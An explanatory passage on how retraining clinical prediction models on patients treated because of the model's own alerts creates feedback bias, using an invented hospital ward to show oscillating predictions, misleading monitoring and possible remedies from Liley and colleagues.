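If a model's accuracy appears to decline, a hospital may retrain it on recent patients. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, compare this to judging the need for influenza vaccination after a successful campaign. Influenza then looks rare, and an analyst who ignored the reason might conclude that people no longer need the vaccine.

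The next table shows the invented ward over two rounds of retraining. The model sends an alert when the predicted risk is 30% or more. As before, clinicians treat 150 of the 200 high-risk patients if they see alerts and none if they don't. Each new version learns only from patients seen while the previous version was in use.

| Version in use | Predicted risk for the 200 | Alerts? | Events among them | Risk the next version learns |
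|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | No | 80 | 40% |
| Original | 40% | Yes | 50 | 25% |
| After first retraining | 25% | No | 80 | 40% |
| After second retraining | 40% | Yes | 50 | 25% |

The first retraining removes the alerts and causes 30 more events a month. The second brings the alerts back, and the cycle continues as long as the hospital keeps retraining. The monitoring results are misleading throughout. The O:E for these patients is 0.63 while the original version is preventing events, and 1.60 with the retrained version, which no longer prevents them.

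Clinicians may respond more gradually. Suppose the share of these patients that they treat equals the predicted risk, so a prediction of 40% leads them to treat 40%. The event rate is then 32%, which the next version predicts. The two versions after that predict 33.6% and 33.3%, and the predictions settle there. Liley and colleagues prove that, if higher predictions always lead to more treatment, only one prediction matches the event rate it leads to. Successive predictions oscillate around that value and settle on it if clinicians' response is mild enough. If the response is too strong, the predictions end up alternating between two values, as in the table.

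A model that has settled can still be a poor one. Its prediction of 33.3% is well calibrated because it correctly predicts the result of its own use. But clinicians now treat a third of the patients instead of 40%, and about 67 of the 200 have the event each month instead of 64. Clinicians can no longer tell from the model's accuracy that the patients' untreated risk is 40%. Liley and colleagues also show that a better training method can produce a model that looks worse on the new data, so a hospital might reject an improvement.

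Regulators' guidance doesn't fully address this problem. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed allowing updates if developers monitored performance, an approach Liley and colleagues call "potentially seriously flawed" for this reason. Van Amsterdam and colleagues find that later FDA guidance and a European paper on AI in the life cycle of medicines still focus mainly on predictive performance.

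Retraining is safe if nobody acts on the predictions. Otherwise, Liley and colleagues suggest three approaches. Developers can model the treatments and their effects, which requires more frequent measurements of patients. They can train only on a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates predictions. Or they can keep the model unchanged and adjust how clinicians respond to it, although specifying treatment may bring the system under medical device rules. An extended version of the paper adds a fourth, in which clinicians act on the old model first and then on a new model of the remaining risk. In simplified cases this brings every patient towards the same level of risk, but it may cost far more than the hospital can afford, and in some simulations the predictions became chaotic.

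In the hypothetical ward, the hospital could retrain the model using the 20 flagged patients a month whose alerts it hides. Their event rate would keep the predicted risk near 40%, so the alerts would stay on for other patients. Hiding those 20 alerts would lead to three extra events a month, compared with 30 if the hospital retrained on all patients and the alerts stopped as a result.
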